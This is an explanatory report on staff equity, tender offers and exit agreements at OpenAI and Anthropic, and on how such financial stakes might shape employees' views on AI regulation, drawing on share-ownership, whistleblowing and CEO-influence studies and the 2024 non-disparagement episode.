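# Staff Equity and Tender Offers at AI Companies: Personal Financial Stakes in AI Policy

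## How staff shares and tender offers work, and what regulation could do to their value

AI companies give many of their employees staff equity on top of a salary, either as shares or as rights that pay out like shares. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, this equity has risen so much in value that hundreds of current and former employees have sold millions of dollars' worth each. Staff at Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, have begun to do the same. Both companies were still private, with no stock exchange on which staff could sell, so the companies organised the sales themselves. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, cited an estimate by the technology news site The Information that early employees and investors at the two companies had cashed out about $14 billion in five years.

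These employees also know the systems better than almost anyone outside the companies, and governments take their opinions seriously when considering rules for AI. Their wealth might lead them to favour lighter regulation, or to keep quiet when they want more regulation. How likely either is depends on when employees come to own their equity, who decides whether they may sell it, and how a rule would affect its price.

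### From grant to cash

Employees earn their equity over time, a process called vesting, and forfeit any unvested equity if they leave. Technology start-ups have long used a four-year schedule with a one-year "cliff". Nothing vests for twelve months, then a quarter of the grant vests at once, and the rest vests in instalments. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025), written for the equity-management company Carta, reported that OpenAI had dropped the cliff, so new recruits start earning equity on their first day. Walker attributes the change to competition for researchers, reasoning that OpenAI must fear missing a recruit more than it fears someone leaving after six months with a considerable sum.

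For most of its history, OpenAI did not pay its staff in stock. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary, with caps on what investors and employees could make from it. Employees received profit participation units (PPUs), share-like claims on the subsidiary's future profits. According to Raines's *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, the units vested in four equal yearly parts and employees paid nothing for them. OpenAI told recruits what the units were worth based on the price investors had most recently paid staff for theirs. If the company never made a profit, anyone still holding PPUs would get nothing from them, but a person who had sold in time to a more optimistic investor would get that investor's price. When Raines wrote, OpenAI stood to lose as much as $5 billion that year, so a unit's value depended entirely on other people's expectations.

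OpenAI completed a restructuring on October 28, 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced it on behalf of the board as a simpler structure in which the nonprofit keeps control of the for-profit and holds equity in it worth about $130 billion. Newer staff grants are restricted stock units (RSUs), promises to deliver a share once certain conditions are met. Newspapers call both these and the older profit participation units (PPUs) "shares". The switch to RSUs matters to holders mostly because of tax. According to Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth manager's guide for the company's staff, the gain on a PPU typically counts as a capital gain when the holder sells. An RSU may instead count as ordinary income once there is a chance to sell, and the holder often has to sell part of the holding immediately to cover the tax.

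Vested equity can still be impossible to sell. OpenAI (2025) warned in a public notice that nobody may transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent. The restriction also covers pledging the equity as security for a loan. A transfer without consent is void and may invalidate the equity itself. An employee with $10 million of vested units therefore needs OpenAI's consent to sell even a few of them to pay for a house or a lawyer.

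That leaves a takeover, a stock market listing, or a company-arranged sale. Newsio's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars*, a repost of a CNBC report from June 2024, described OpenAI as too expensive for anyone to buy and with no listing in prospect, so company-arranged sales were the only near-term way to get money out. OpenAI had told staff that it would try to hold one about once a year, if its own condition and the market allowed. Wilson notes that when a company stays private for years, its employees may owe tax on their equity before they can sell any of it to pay the bill.

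Even after a company lists, insiders usually face a lockup, a period during which they may not sell their shares. Aspiriant warns OpenAI staff that a lockup could delay their sales further. They are still well placed by start-up standards. Keegan points out in *OpenAI employees are cashing out their shares, dozens making $30 million each* that staff elsewhere often cannot sell anything until the company lists, whereas OpenAI has let people sell after two years. A company may also attempt a clawback, which means recovering equity or pay that a person has already earned. In 2024, the possibility of a clawback at OpenAI set off a dispute that extended to who could take part in its share sales.

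### OpenAI's tender offers

A tender offer is an organised sale in which holders of a private company's shares may sell a set amount at a set price. It is a form of secondary sale, meaning existing shares change hands and the company raises no new money.

The Japanese investor SoftBank's purchase of OpenAI shares at the end of 2024 is a useful example because Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, reported most of its terms. The price was $210 a share, in line with the $157 billion valuation from OpenAI's funding round that October. Sellers had to have received their equity more than two years earlier. About 400 current and former employees qualified, while OpenAI had more than 2,000 staff at the time. They had until December 24 to decide whether to sell and how much, up to $10 million each. OpenAI put the stock eligible for sale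 at $2 billion, but SoftBank had agreed to buy no more than $1.6 billion. If people offered more than that, current employees could still sell their full $10 million, but former employees were guaranteed only $2 million.

Earlier sales had favoured current staff more heavily. Newsio reports that in at least two of them, former employees could sell up to $2 million in shares and typically had to wait months longer to do so, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Former employees who had joined competitors sold separately, either directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved. OpenAI said this was because the law requires it to give every buyer and seller in a tender offer certain information, which in past offers had included detailed accounts and unannounced dealings with Microsoft. The exit paperwork also required sellers to comply with "all applicable company policies,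 as determined by OpenAI". OpenAI maintained that every eligible person had been able to sell at the same price, wherever they worked and whatever they had signed.

OpenAI's valuation in staff share sales has climbed steeply. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, the startup behind ChatGPT, discusses tender offer* (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, put it at $14 billion in the 2021 sale and described talks about a new sale at $29 billion. The Information reported that the new sale went through at about $27 billion, when OpenAI had about 400 employees. Six months later, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital was arranging another at more than $80 billion, which The Information calculated was over 60 times the company's annualised revenue. The board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 delayed the deal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation*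 (2024) reported its completion the following February, after Altman had returned to his post.

OpenAI's October 2025 share sale was several times larger than any before it. Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX*, reported that current and former employees had sold about $6.6 billion of stock to outside investors. Bloomberg and CNBC both reported a $500 billion valuation as the deal closed, though some later accounts give a lower figure. OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million at the investors' request. More than 600 people sold, and about 75 of them reached the limit, according to the Wall Street Journal figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires* puts the average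 at close to $11 million. Seventy-five people at $30 million each account for $2.25 billion, which leaves an average of roughly $8 million for everyone else.

They could have sold about $3.7 billion more. Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025), another CNBC repost, says that OpenAI had authorised the sale of $10.3 billion in shares and that only about two-thirds of that was sold. A person briefed on internal discussions told CNBC that the company took this as a vote of confidence. One would expect the company to see it that way, and tax planning could explain part of the shortfall. Still, they kept a financial interest in the share price through the unsold shares and any holdings outside the sale.

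In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, which cited Bloomberg. In earlier sales, outside investors had bought the shares. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June and was reportedly considering delaying it.

| Date | Buyer | Amount sold | Valuation of OpenAI | Sellers and limits | Reported by |
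|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | — | — | $14 billion | — | SiliconANGLE, Newsio |
| April–June 2023 | Thrive Capital and others | — | about $27 billion | — | The Information, Newsio |
| November 2023–March 2024 | Thrive Capital and others | — | $86 billion | — | Bloomberg, Newsio |
| Late 2024 | SoftBank | up to $1.6 billion ($1.5 billion according to CNBC) | $157 billion | about 400 eligible, at $210 a share; limit $10 million | Goldman, Newsio |
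| October 2025 | Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX, T. Rowe Price | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | over 600 sellers; about 75 at the $30 million limit | Ghaffary, The Decoder |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | about $7 billion | $852 billion | — | CTech |

These six sales are the best documented, but there were others. Wilson cites a count of at least eight in the five years to June 2026, worth more than $9 billion to OpenAI's employees. The sale of August 2026 brings the total to more than $16 billion. The table omits SoftBank's purchase of $1 billion of staff shares at a $300 billion valuation, which *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) mentions as complete by August 2025. It also omits a SoftBank deal for about $240 million with a small group of current and former employees, which The Information uncovered.

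Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta, which build competing models, hold stock in listed companies (Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet). Once it has vested, they can sell it on the open market, except during the closed periods around company results. They don't have to wait for their employer to organise a sale, or worry that they will be excluded from one after they resign. Their shares also depend less on AI, since Alphabet and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising. If advanced AI models made up a tenth of such a company's value, a rule that cut the worth of that business by 20% would lower the share price by 2%. At a company with no other business, the same rule would lower it by 20%. The sums at stake for an individual can be just as big at Alphabet and Meta, and unvested stock ties people to those companies too. Ghaffary notes that Meta was offering researchers nine-figure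 packages. But only staff at the private AI developers hold fortunes that depend on one company with one line of business, and that they can sell only when the company allows it.

### Four routes from equity to policy views

Equity could affect what staff think and say about regulation in at least four ways. These are easy to confuse, but each would produce different evidence.

Equity pay may affect who joins and who stays. Someone who expects AI to go badly, or OpenAI to fail, has little reason to accept pay in units that are worth something only if the company thrives. Optimists have more reason to accept, and vesting then gives them a reason to stay. Clark and Ghaffary both describe the share sales as a way to keep staff whom Meta and others would like to hire. Employees who could have sold at a $500 billion valuation and chose not to presumably expect, on average, that OpenAI will be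 worth more. If equity affected only who joins and who stays, employees would have held their views before they owned any shares, and taking the shares away would not change those views.

Motivated reasoning affects people after they join a company. It is the tendency to reach the conclusion one would like to be true, by looking harder for arguments that support it and accepting them more easily. An engineer whose savings depend on OpenAI's growth may find the objections to a safety bill persuasive without intending to protect those savings or realizing that they are doing so. If this is happening, we would expect opinions to shift after a grant or as the share price rises, and to shift as much in anonymous surveys as in public.

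Fear of losing equity can change what people are willing to say without changing their opinions. The fear depends on the employer having some power over the equity, which transfer restrictions and eligibility rules give it even if it never uses that power. In May 2024, a former employee wrote to OpenAI that the company had questions to answer before he and others could "feel safe from retaliation against us via our vested equity", Newsio reports. Current staff also have to worry about dismissal, which ends vesting. A gap between what people say in private and what they will put their names to would be a sign of this fear.

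Direct self-interest is the simplest of the four. A shareholder works out that a rule would lower the value of their shares and opposes it for that reason. The price of a share is in effect a forecast of future profits, and a rule can lower that forecast by adding costs, holding back a product or making the company liable for harm. When investors value a company at 60 times its revenue, nearly all of the forecast depends on growth that has not happened yet, so a limit on how fast the company may build or release models would probably lower the share price far more than the salaries of extra compliance staff would. Employees who reasoned this way would oppose expensive rules, ignore cheap ones, and care more the more shares they owned.

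### Why regulation might raise the value of a stake

Regulation could also raise the value of a company's shares, because a rule may burden its rivals more than the company itself. The cost of testing a model for dangerous abilities, or of writing reports for a regulator, does not grow in proportion to revenue, so it weighs more on a small developer than on a large one. A developer that already runs the tests voluntarily loses little when the law requires them, and gains if competitors that had skipped them must now pay for them. Much depends on how the law is drafted, since one that applies only above some threshold of size or computing power exempts small rivals and burdens the companies whose staff hold the most valuable equity.

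A rule may also prevent a disaster that would make the shares worthless. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, or the political reaction to one, wiping out the shares' value, and that a safety rule would lower the company's value by 2% if no catastrophe came. Shareholders would break even if the rule cut that chance to about 8.2%, and gain if it cut it further, because a 91.8% chance of keeping 98% of the value is worth about the same as a 90% chance of keeping all of it. A shareholder who took such risks seriously could therefore favour strict rules purely out of self-interest. An accident at a careless rival might also bring down the whole industry, and only a rule that binds every company protects against that. The argument is weaker for people who mean to sell at the next tender offer, because they will have their money before most of the danger arrives.

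An employee who has already sold $10 million or $30 million of stock has the money to cope with being dismissed, losing any remaining equity or paying lawyers, and so is in a better position to criticise the company than a colleague who is equally wealthy on paper but still has a mortgage. Some OpenAI sellers also put remaining shares into donor-advised funds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. These are charitable accounts that give donors a tax deduction when they contribute and make grants later, and an employer cannot take back the money in them. The proceeds of a past tender offer therefore make it easier for staff to risk falling out with the company, but the prospect of another gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI has required staff to wait two years before selling, so its recent recruits have had the prospect of a sale but no proceeds.

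### An illustrative example

Suppose an employee holds $11 million of vested equity, about what the average seller took out of OpenAI in October 2025. The other figures in this example are invented. A proposed safety rule would lower the company's value by 2%, which would reduce the employee's stake by $220,000. Colleagues are collecting signatures for a letter that supports the rule, and each extra signature raises its chance of passing by 1 in 100,000. The expected cost of signing through the share price is therefore $220,000 divided by 100,000, or $2.20. If there is also a 5% chance that the company retaliates and the employee loses the whole stake, the expected cost of retaliation is $550,000, which is 250,000 times as much.

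Let *S* be the employee's stake, *v* the fraction of its value that the rule would destroy, *p* the amount by which one signature changes the rule's chance of passing, and *r* the chance of losing the whole stake in retaliation. The expected loss from signing is *p* × *v* × *S* through the share price and *r* × *S* through retaliation. The ratio of the second to the first is *r* / (*p* × *v*), which does not depend on the size of the stake. With the numbers above, retaliation is the larger expected loss if its chance exceeds 1 in 5 million.

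A 5% chance of losing the stake is surely too high for many situations. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and exclusion from a single sale, or dismissal with the loss of unvested equity, would be more likely than losing everything. Yet even at a 0.1% chance, the expected cost is $11,000, or 5,000 times the $2.20 cost through the share price. The $2.20 would matter more only if an employee were almost certain of being safe, and it is too small to deter anyone from signing a letter they believe in.

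By the same arithmetic, an ordinary employee could expect to gain only $2.20 by signing a letter against the rule. Direct self-interest therefore gives staff no reason to campaign in either direction. If many engineers campaign against a bill, it is more likely because they sincerely think it is bad, whatever led them to that view, or because they expect their employer to notice and approve.

The financial incentive is larger for people with real influence. A chief executive or head of policy who negotiates with legislators might shift the odds by 1 in 100, which would be worth $2,200 to someone with the same $11 million stake, and senior people often own much more. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, stated in court that he holds shares worth roughly $30 billion, The Decoder reports. Two per cent of that is $600 million, so a 1-in-100 influence on the outcome would be worth $6 million to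 him. A company's lobbyists act for all its shareholders together and are more likely to affect the outcome than any single signature. It is reasonable to suspect calculated self-interest in boardrooms and organised political spending, but it is a poor explanation of what one researcher signs.

Selection and motivated reasoning do not depend on this calculation, because neither requires anyone to weigh the consequences of an act. An employee who would be $220,000 poorer under the rule has a reason to hope that it is a bad rule, even with almost no chance of affecting whether it passes. For ordinary staff, fear is therefore most likely to matter when they must speak under their own names and the company still controls their equity. It should hardly matter when they vote or answer an anonymous survey, so any tilt against regulation there would have to come from who they were when they joined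 or what they have since come to believe. Once a company has listed and the lockup has ended, staff can sell their vested shares without permission. The employer then loses most of its hold over those shares, but staff who keep them still stand to lose the $220,000.

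## What studies show about owning shares and political views

Shareholders differ from other people in age, income and other ways, and many held their political views before they bought shares. A survey that found them more hostile to regulation would therefore not show whether the shares were the cause. Researchers have avoided this problem by studying people who became shareholders without choosing to, either because they won shares in a lottery or because their telephone company listed on the stock exchange. None of these studies concerned AI, and the sums were small. Employees with stock options more closely resemble staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, but studies of employees are harder to interpret because stock options and chief executives are not assigned at random.

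### Experiments that gave people shares

Jha and Shayo (2018), in *Valuing Peace*, describe an experiment that began about six weeks before Israel's March 2015 election. They offered 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish voters, chosen at random, either shares or vouchers to buy shares, worth about $50 or $100. The other 309 got nothing. The shares tracked Israeli or Palestinian companies and stock indexes. Each week, for up to seven weeks, participants could trade up to a tenth of their holding. Anyone who failed to enter a decision lost that tenth, which gave participants a reason to follow the market. The researchers sent them no political material and asked about politics in separate surveys that looked unrelated. When asked at the end what the study might teach, only one participant mentioned the election.

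In Israel, the left and right differ mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians, with the left more willing to make concessions for peace. Left-wing parties won 30.9% of the votes in the group offered shares and 24.8% in the control group. Right-wing parties won 31.2% and 35.8%, respectively. The evidence for the fall in the right-wing vote is weaker, because after adjustment for people's backgrounds, a difference that large would appear about 7 times in 100 even if the shares had no effect.

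Moves towards peace tend to raise share prices in the region, so Jha and Shayo had planned a test of whether shareholders were voting out of self-interest. They made about a third of the shareholders sell everything the weekend before the election, and these people moved left at least as much as those who still had money in the market. Holding $100 rather than $50 also made little difference. But the shareholders' opinion of the policy had changed. They became more willing to accept specific concessions, such as dividing Jerusalem, and they predicted better economic results from a peace agreement. Some of the shift in voting intentions was still there a year later. In the version of *Valuing Peace* published in 2019, Jha and Shayo again conclude that a direct material incentive does not account for the votes.

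Owning shares moved people to the right politically in an experiment in England. For *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021), Margalit and Shayo gave a national sample of adults money to invest over six weeks. Their earlier draft, *How do Markets Shape Preferences?* (2017), puts the sum at up to £50 each, but gives the sample size as 1,560 in one place and about 2,700 in another. Investors' views on fairness, redistribution and the role of luck in success shifted rightwards by 9–12% of the distance between Labour and Conservative voters. The shift was 11–14% among those who invested real money in company shares. There was no significant change among people who invested pretend money or people whose assets followed the results of baseball teams.

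Real investors also moved right on policy, including financial regulation and taxes on gains from shares. This is the closest either experiment comes to showing that shareholders want lighter rules for the businesses they invest in. Support for letting people put their national insurance savings into the stock market rose by about 7.5 percentage points, from roughly 24%. Margalit and Shayo write in VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views* that the effect had largely lasted a year later.

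The two results can be reconciled. Israeli participants moved left on peace, while their views on economic policy hardly changed and, if anything, drifted right. In both countries, people who followed the markets for a few weeks became more supportive of policies they had come to think were good for the economy or for investors. This does not quite match any of the four routes from equity to policy views. The experiments assigned shares at random, so selection played no part, and nobody had to fear an employer's reaction. The Israelis who had already sold their shares had no holding left to protect. A small stake seems to have made people pay attention to things they had previously ignored. However, the two experiments are not fully independent, since Shayo worked on both.

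### Finnish telephone customers

In *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior*, Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila (2013) used a natural experiment in Finland. Many Finnish telephone companies belonged to their customers, who had to acquire a certificate in the company to get a landline. In 1998 and 1999, three of these 17 companies listed on the stock exchange, and each certificate turned into shares worth between €262 and €3,088, depending on the company. This gave listed shares to about 120,000 people who had owned none. They had not decided to invest, and on paper they were no richer than before.

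The researchers compared about 2,300 postcode areas at the 1995 and 2003 elections. They estimated that when an area's share-ownership rate rose by a tenth, the main right-of-centre party's vote rose by 1.3% to 3.1% of its previous level. In their strictest model, the conversions raised share ownership by about 71%, which implies a gain of roughly one percentage point for a party that had averaged 12.5%. The published version of *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* reports a larger effect, of 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

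The financial incentive was also tiny here. Kaustia and colleagues calculate that cutting the tax rate by one percentage point would have gained a new shareholder about 60 cents more a year. The number of people in an area who had sold their shares made no reliable difference to later voting. The researchers suggest that owning shares led people to look at political questions as investors would.

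The Finnish evidence is about areas, so it cannot show which individuals changed their votes. Only three companies converted, one of them in Helsinki, and something else particular to those regions might have affected the vote. Kaustia and colleagues matched the areas with others that had similar earlier voting trends, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Introducing a newer paper on financial markets and party identification, Camp notes that few studies have treated exposure to markets as a cause of political attitudes. Camp finds this unsurprising, partly because people choose whether to invest.

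### From a day's wages to millions of dollars

The Israeli participants held shares worth about a day's average wage. The average seller in OpenAI's October 2025 tender offer received close to $11 million, more than 100,000 times the larger of the two Israeli allocations. Jha and Shayo think bigger stakes would probably create direct incentives, so their result at $100 is not evidence that self-interest is absent at $11 million. One employee's signature can do little to help a bill pass, which is a better reason to doubt that self-interest drives ordinary staff.

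The concentration of AI employees' wealth in one company also matters. Many of the Israelis held shares in a single bank or telephone company too, but a bad year for it would have cost them only a few dollars. People with a little money in the market as a whole gain from whatever helps the economy, and the Israeli participants came to believe that peace would help it. A rule on AI could help the economy but hurt OpenAI, which would give an OpenAI shareholder and the owner of an index fund opposite interests.

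People new to investing probably had the most to learn from owning shares. In Israel the effect was somewhat larger among people who had not traded shares in the previous six months, and in England 62% of the sample had never invested in the stock market. AI researchers already follow their employer's fortunes because they work there, and many will have owned other shares before. They would presumably learn less from an equity grant than a first-time investor learned from £50 of shares.

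Many AI company employees also have firm opinions about the dangers of AI, sometimes from long before they were hired. Voters with strong religious or territorial commitments in the Israeli experiment are a rough parallel. Owning shares had no measurable effect on how settlers in the West Bank voted, and only a weak effect on how religious and ultra-Orthodox voters did. Yet religious voters' attitudes to peace concessions changed about as much as those of secular voters, so they could evidently change their minds on an issue without switching their political allegiance. An AI researcher whose social circle worries about catastrophe might likewise become more sceptical about particular clauses of a bill and still sign a letter supporting it.

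If the experiments are a guide, staff should become modestly more sympathetic to their industry after they first receive equity. Larger holdings should add little to this effect, and selling shares at a tender offer should not reverse it. Among 1,000 employees, a shift as large as the one towards the Israeli left would move about 60 people. That is enough to tip an evenly divided staff but could not explain a petition that nearly everybody signed.

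### Stock options and whistleblowers

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so it pays only if the share price rises above that level. When a company overstates its profits, its share price usually goes up, and employees with options gain until the overstatement is discovered. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, investigated whether companies that overstate profits grant more options to ordinary staff, and whether those that do are less likely to face a whistleblower.

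The study examined class actions in which shareholders had accused companies of misreporting. According to Posner's (2016) summary on the law firm Cooley's blog, it covered 784 cases at 663 companies from 1996 to 2011. During the alleged misreporting, these companies granted ordinary staff options over an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at comparison companies. Among the accused companies, those without a whistleblower granted options over 2.44% of their shares, while those with a whistleblower granted 1.37%. The difference in the total options employees held was proportionally similar, at 6.14% and 3.47%.

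One of the three researchers told the Wall Street Journal that this was "a straightforward story" of companies paying people not to speak up, but in their paper they call the evidence "circumstantial" because they could not observe why anyone did or did not report. Sloan (2016), in a published *Discussion of* the paper, agrees that the evidence is circumstantial, finds several aspects of the results puzzling and wants further research to rule out other explanations. The figures also give some reason for caution. The accused companies were already granting options over 2.17% of their shares before the misreporting began, so more than half of their lead over the comparison group cannot have been a response to it. Companies that are generous with options may differ in other ways, such as how fast they are growing or how loyal their staff feel.

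A related study makes it more plausible that options affect how ordinary staff behave. In *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) found that companies whose ordinary staff received more options did more to manipulate their reported earnings, mainly by changing business decisions rather than the accounts. The link was weaker at companies under closer monitoring. A shortage of cash or an overvalued share price might lead a company both to grant options and to manipulate its earnings, but these factors did not explain the pattern.

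One whistleblower can achieve more than one person who signs a letter. A single credible report can end a fraud and bring down the share price, so an employee with a large stake has a financial reason to stay silent even without a threat of retaliation. The same would be true of an AI employee who knows that the company has hidden a safety failure, but it would hardly apply to one who merely thinks a bill is a good idea. Given the finding by Call and colleagues, one would therefore expect staff equity to suppress damaging facts more than opinions, and those who do disclose such facts to tend to hold little equity or to have given it up. Under a US scheme that took effect in 2011, employees who report securities fraud can at least hope for a reward of 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, but the scheme offers nothing to someone whose concern about AI involves no breach of securities law.

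Experiments on whistleblowing suggest that timing matters too. In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft still under revision, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson tested 211 people's willingness to report a fraud, varying whether their options would vest soon and whether the options were currently worth anything. People with valuable options were more willing to report than people with worthless ones when vesting was close, but less willing when it was far off. Part of the explanation is self-interest, since half of the employees who held options said they would sell their stock if they discovered a fraud and had the chance. The draft also cites a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman, who found that people with stock they could sell freely were less willing to report than people with restricted stock.

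An AI employee with years of vesting ahead resembles the people in the draft who had valuable options and a long wait. Those people were less inclined to report fraud than people with worthless options. The two studies make different predictions about the weeks around a tender offer. Rose and colleagues' result suggests that people will keep quiet while they have a chance to sell, because bad news could lower the price. The other study suggests that people are more willing to speak when a payout is near, provided they can sell first. If either is right, resignations and public criticism should cluster after tender offers close. However, participants were responding to imaginary frauds, and a real employee would also have a career and colleagues to think about.

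### Employees who follow their chief executive

Employees may also adopt their chief executive's politics, which could look much like an effect of owning equity. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang (2017), in *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?*, studied donations to federal candidates between 1999 and 2014 by people at the 1,500 companies in a broad American share index. Employees gave almost three times as much to candidates their chief executive supported as to other candidates. The data come from federal records, which seldom include donations under $200, so the estimate applies to the politically active minority.

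Employees may support the same politicians as their chief executive because the chief executive influences them, or because people in the same industry tend to like the same politicians. To separate the two explanations, Babenko and colleagues looked at what happened when a chief executive left. Employees' donations moved towards the candidates the successor favoured, even when the predecessor had retired or died, and showed no sign of moving that way before the change. The effect was about five times as strong at companies that reported spending money on openly urging staff to support or oppose a candidate. At the coal company Murray Energy, 95.5% of what employees gave to the chief executive's candidates arrived within a week of his appeals.

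Babenko and colleagues could neither prove nor rule out coercion. The influence was greatest among employees who gave to candidates of both parties and were presumably less certain of their choice. This suggests that some of it worked by informing employees rather than coercing them. People with settled views on AI should be harder to influence.

Their published version (2020) also reports that share prices did better when the chief executive's candidates won than when the employees' candidates did. Left to themselves, employees evidently do not donate as a shareholder would want them to. This suggests that employees are not normally loyal to their company's share price, but most people at large listed companies own little of their employer, so it may not hold for someone with $11 million at stake.

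These results mean that staff at AI companies who oppose a bill alongside their chief executive may be influenced by the executive's views rather than by their own financial stake. It could help to compare two AI developers whose staff hold similar stakes but whose leaders take opposite positions on regulation. If equity matters more, both groups of staff should lean against costly rules, and if leadership matters more, each group should lean towards its own chief executive's position. The second pattern would still not prove that leaders influence their staff, because people choose which company to join partly for what its leaders believe.

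Employees were also more likely to leave if their political donations conflicted with their chief executive's, according to the 2020 version. A company's current staff will therefore seem more united than the full group of people who have worked there, and its best-informed critics will often be former employees.

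## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI stood to lose their vested equity unless they promised never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms on the news site Vox, and OpenAI abandoned them within a week. This remains the best-documented case of an AI company using equity to stop former staff from criticising it.

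### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI's employees held their profit participation units (PPUs) through a holding company called Aestas. Under its incorporation documents, anyone who left had 60 days to sign a "general release" or forfeit their vested units. In a general release, a departing employee usually just agrees not to sue over things that have already happened, so someone who read the clause on joining would have had little reason to expect anything worse.

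The release that people received on leaving went much further. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, described an agreement with non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses that lasted for the rest of the person's life. Signers could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Former employees who signed therefore still risked losing all their unsold units if they criticized OpenAI in a single interview.

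Piper published many of the documents in a second Vox article on May 22. Under the separation letter, departing employees had to sign "within 60 days in order to retain such Units". A contract normally requires each side to give something, called consideration, but OpenAI gave only equity the employee had already earned in return for lifelong silence.

In two cases that Piper reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven days instead of 60. One employee asked for another week to get legal advice, and a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was only doing things "by the book". Most departing employees signed. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Piper that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious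 and unusual".

One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units, but sent new paperwork that barred him from all future tender offers unless he signed. Because OpenAI had no stock market listing in prospect, he would have kept his units but lost his only foreseeable chance to sell them. The company could still have truthfully said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

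The incorporation documents gave OpenAI other powers over people who had left. At its sole discretion, it could cut to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed and decide who took part in tender offers.

The power to cancel vested equity was more unusual than the power to control share sales. Piper points out that non-disclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but that putting vested equity at risk to enforce one is not. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies "generally leave themselves a lot of discretion" over the resale of their shares, according to Newsio. Staff at other private AI companies are therefore more likely to worry about being left out of a sale than about losing their equity outright, and they may worry even if nobody at the company mentions the possibility.

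### Altman's and Kwon's accounts

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day, Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged on social media that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He wrote that OpenAI had never used it, that he had not known about it and should have, and that he was embarrassed. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019. He wrote that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

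The documents Piper published four days later made these accounts harder to believe. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on April 10, 2023. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely, so Altman's signature does not prove that he knew. Kwon's is harder to explain, because the condition was a central point of the letter. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologised for the distress caused but did not answer.

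Whether the executives knew matters for judging them, but departing employees received the same letter and deadline either way.

OpenAI then agreed to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and to release former staff from the ones they had signed. According to Quartz, OpenAI made an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company also promises not to criticise the person. Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI wrote to former employees on May 23 to say it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed.

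Outsiders still found it hard to tell which former OpenAI staff were free to criticise the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online forum post from the time, noted how few people had publicly confirmed their release. The title refers to "warrant canaries", public statements by companies that they have never received a secret demand for customer data. A company can remove its statement after it receives a demand, which lets readers infer that one arrived. Former staff could likewise announce that they were free to speak, but a missing announcement was only weak evidence that someone was still bound, because many people don't want to discuss an old employer in public.

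Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, confirmed in a public comment in July 2024 that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that it had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them since June, and would not enforce old ones against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. He also acknowledged that some of the agreements had left it unclear whether people could reveal that they had signed. Severance is normally extra money, so employees who decline it keep everything they have earned. Anthropic's departing staff therefore faced much less pressure to sign than OpenAI's did, although those who accepted the money were no freer to criticise the company.

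### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He explained online that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than people. He refused to sign the exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his vested equity at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo wrote that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

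When he made his decision in April, he had good reason to expect to lose the units. He kept them because OpenAI's promise in May also covered people who had not signed.

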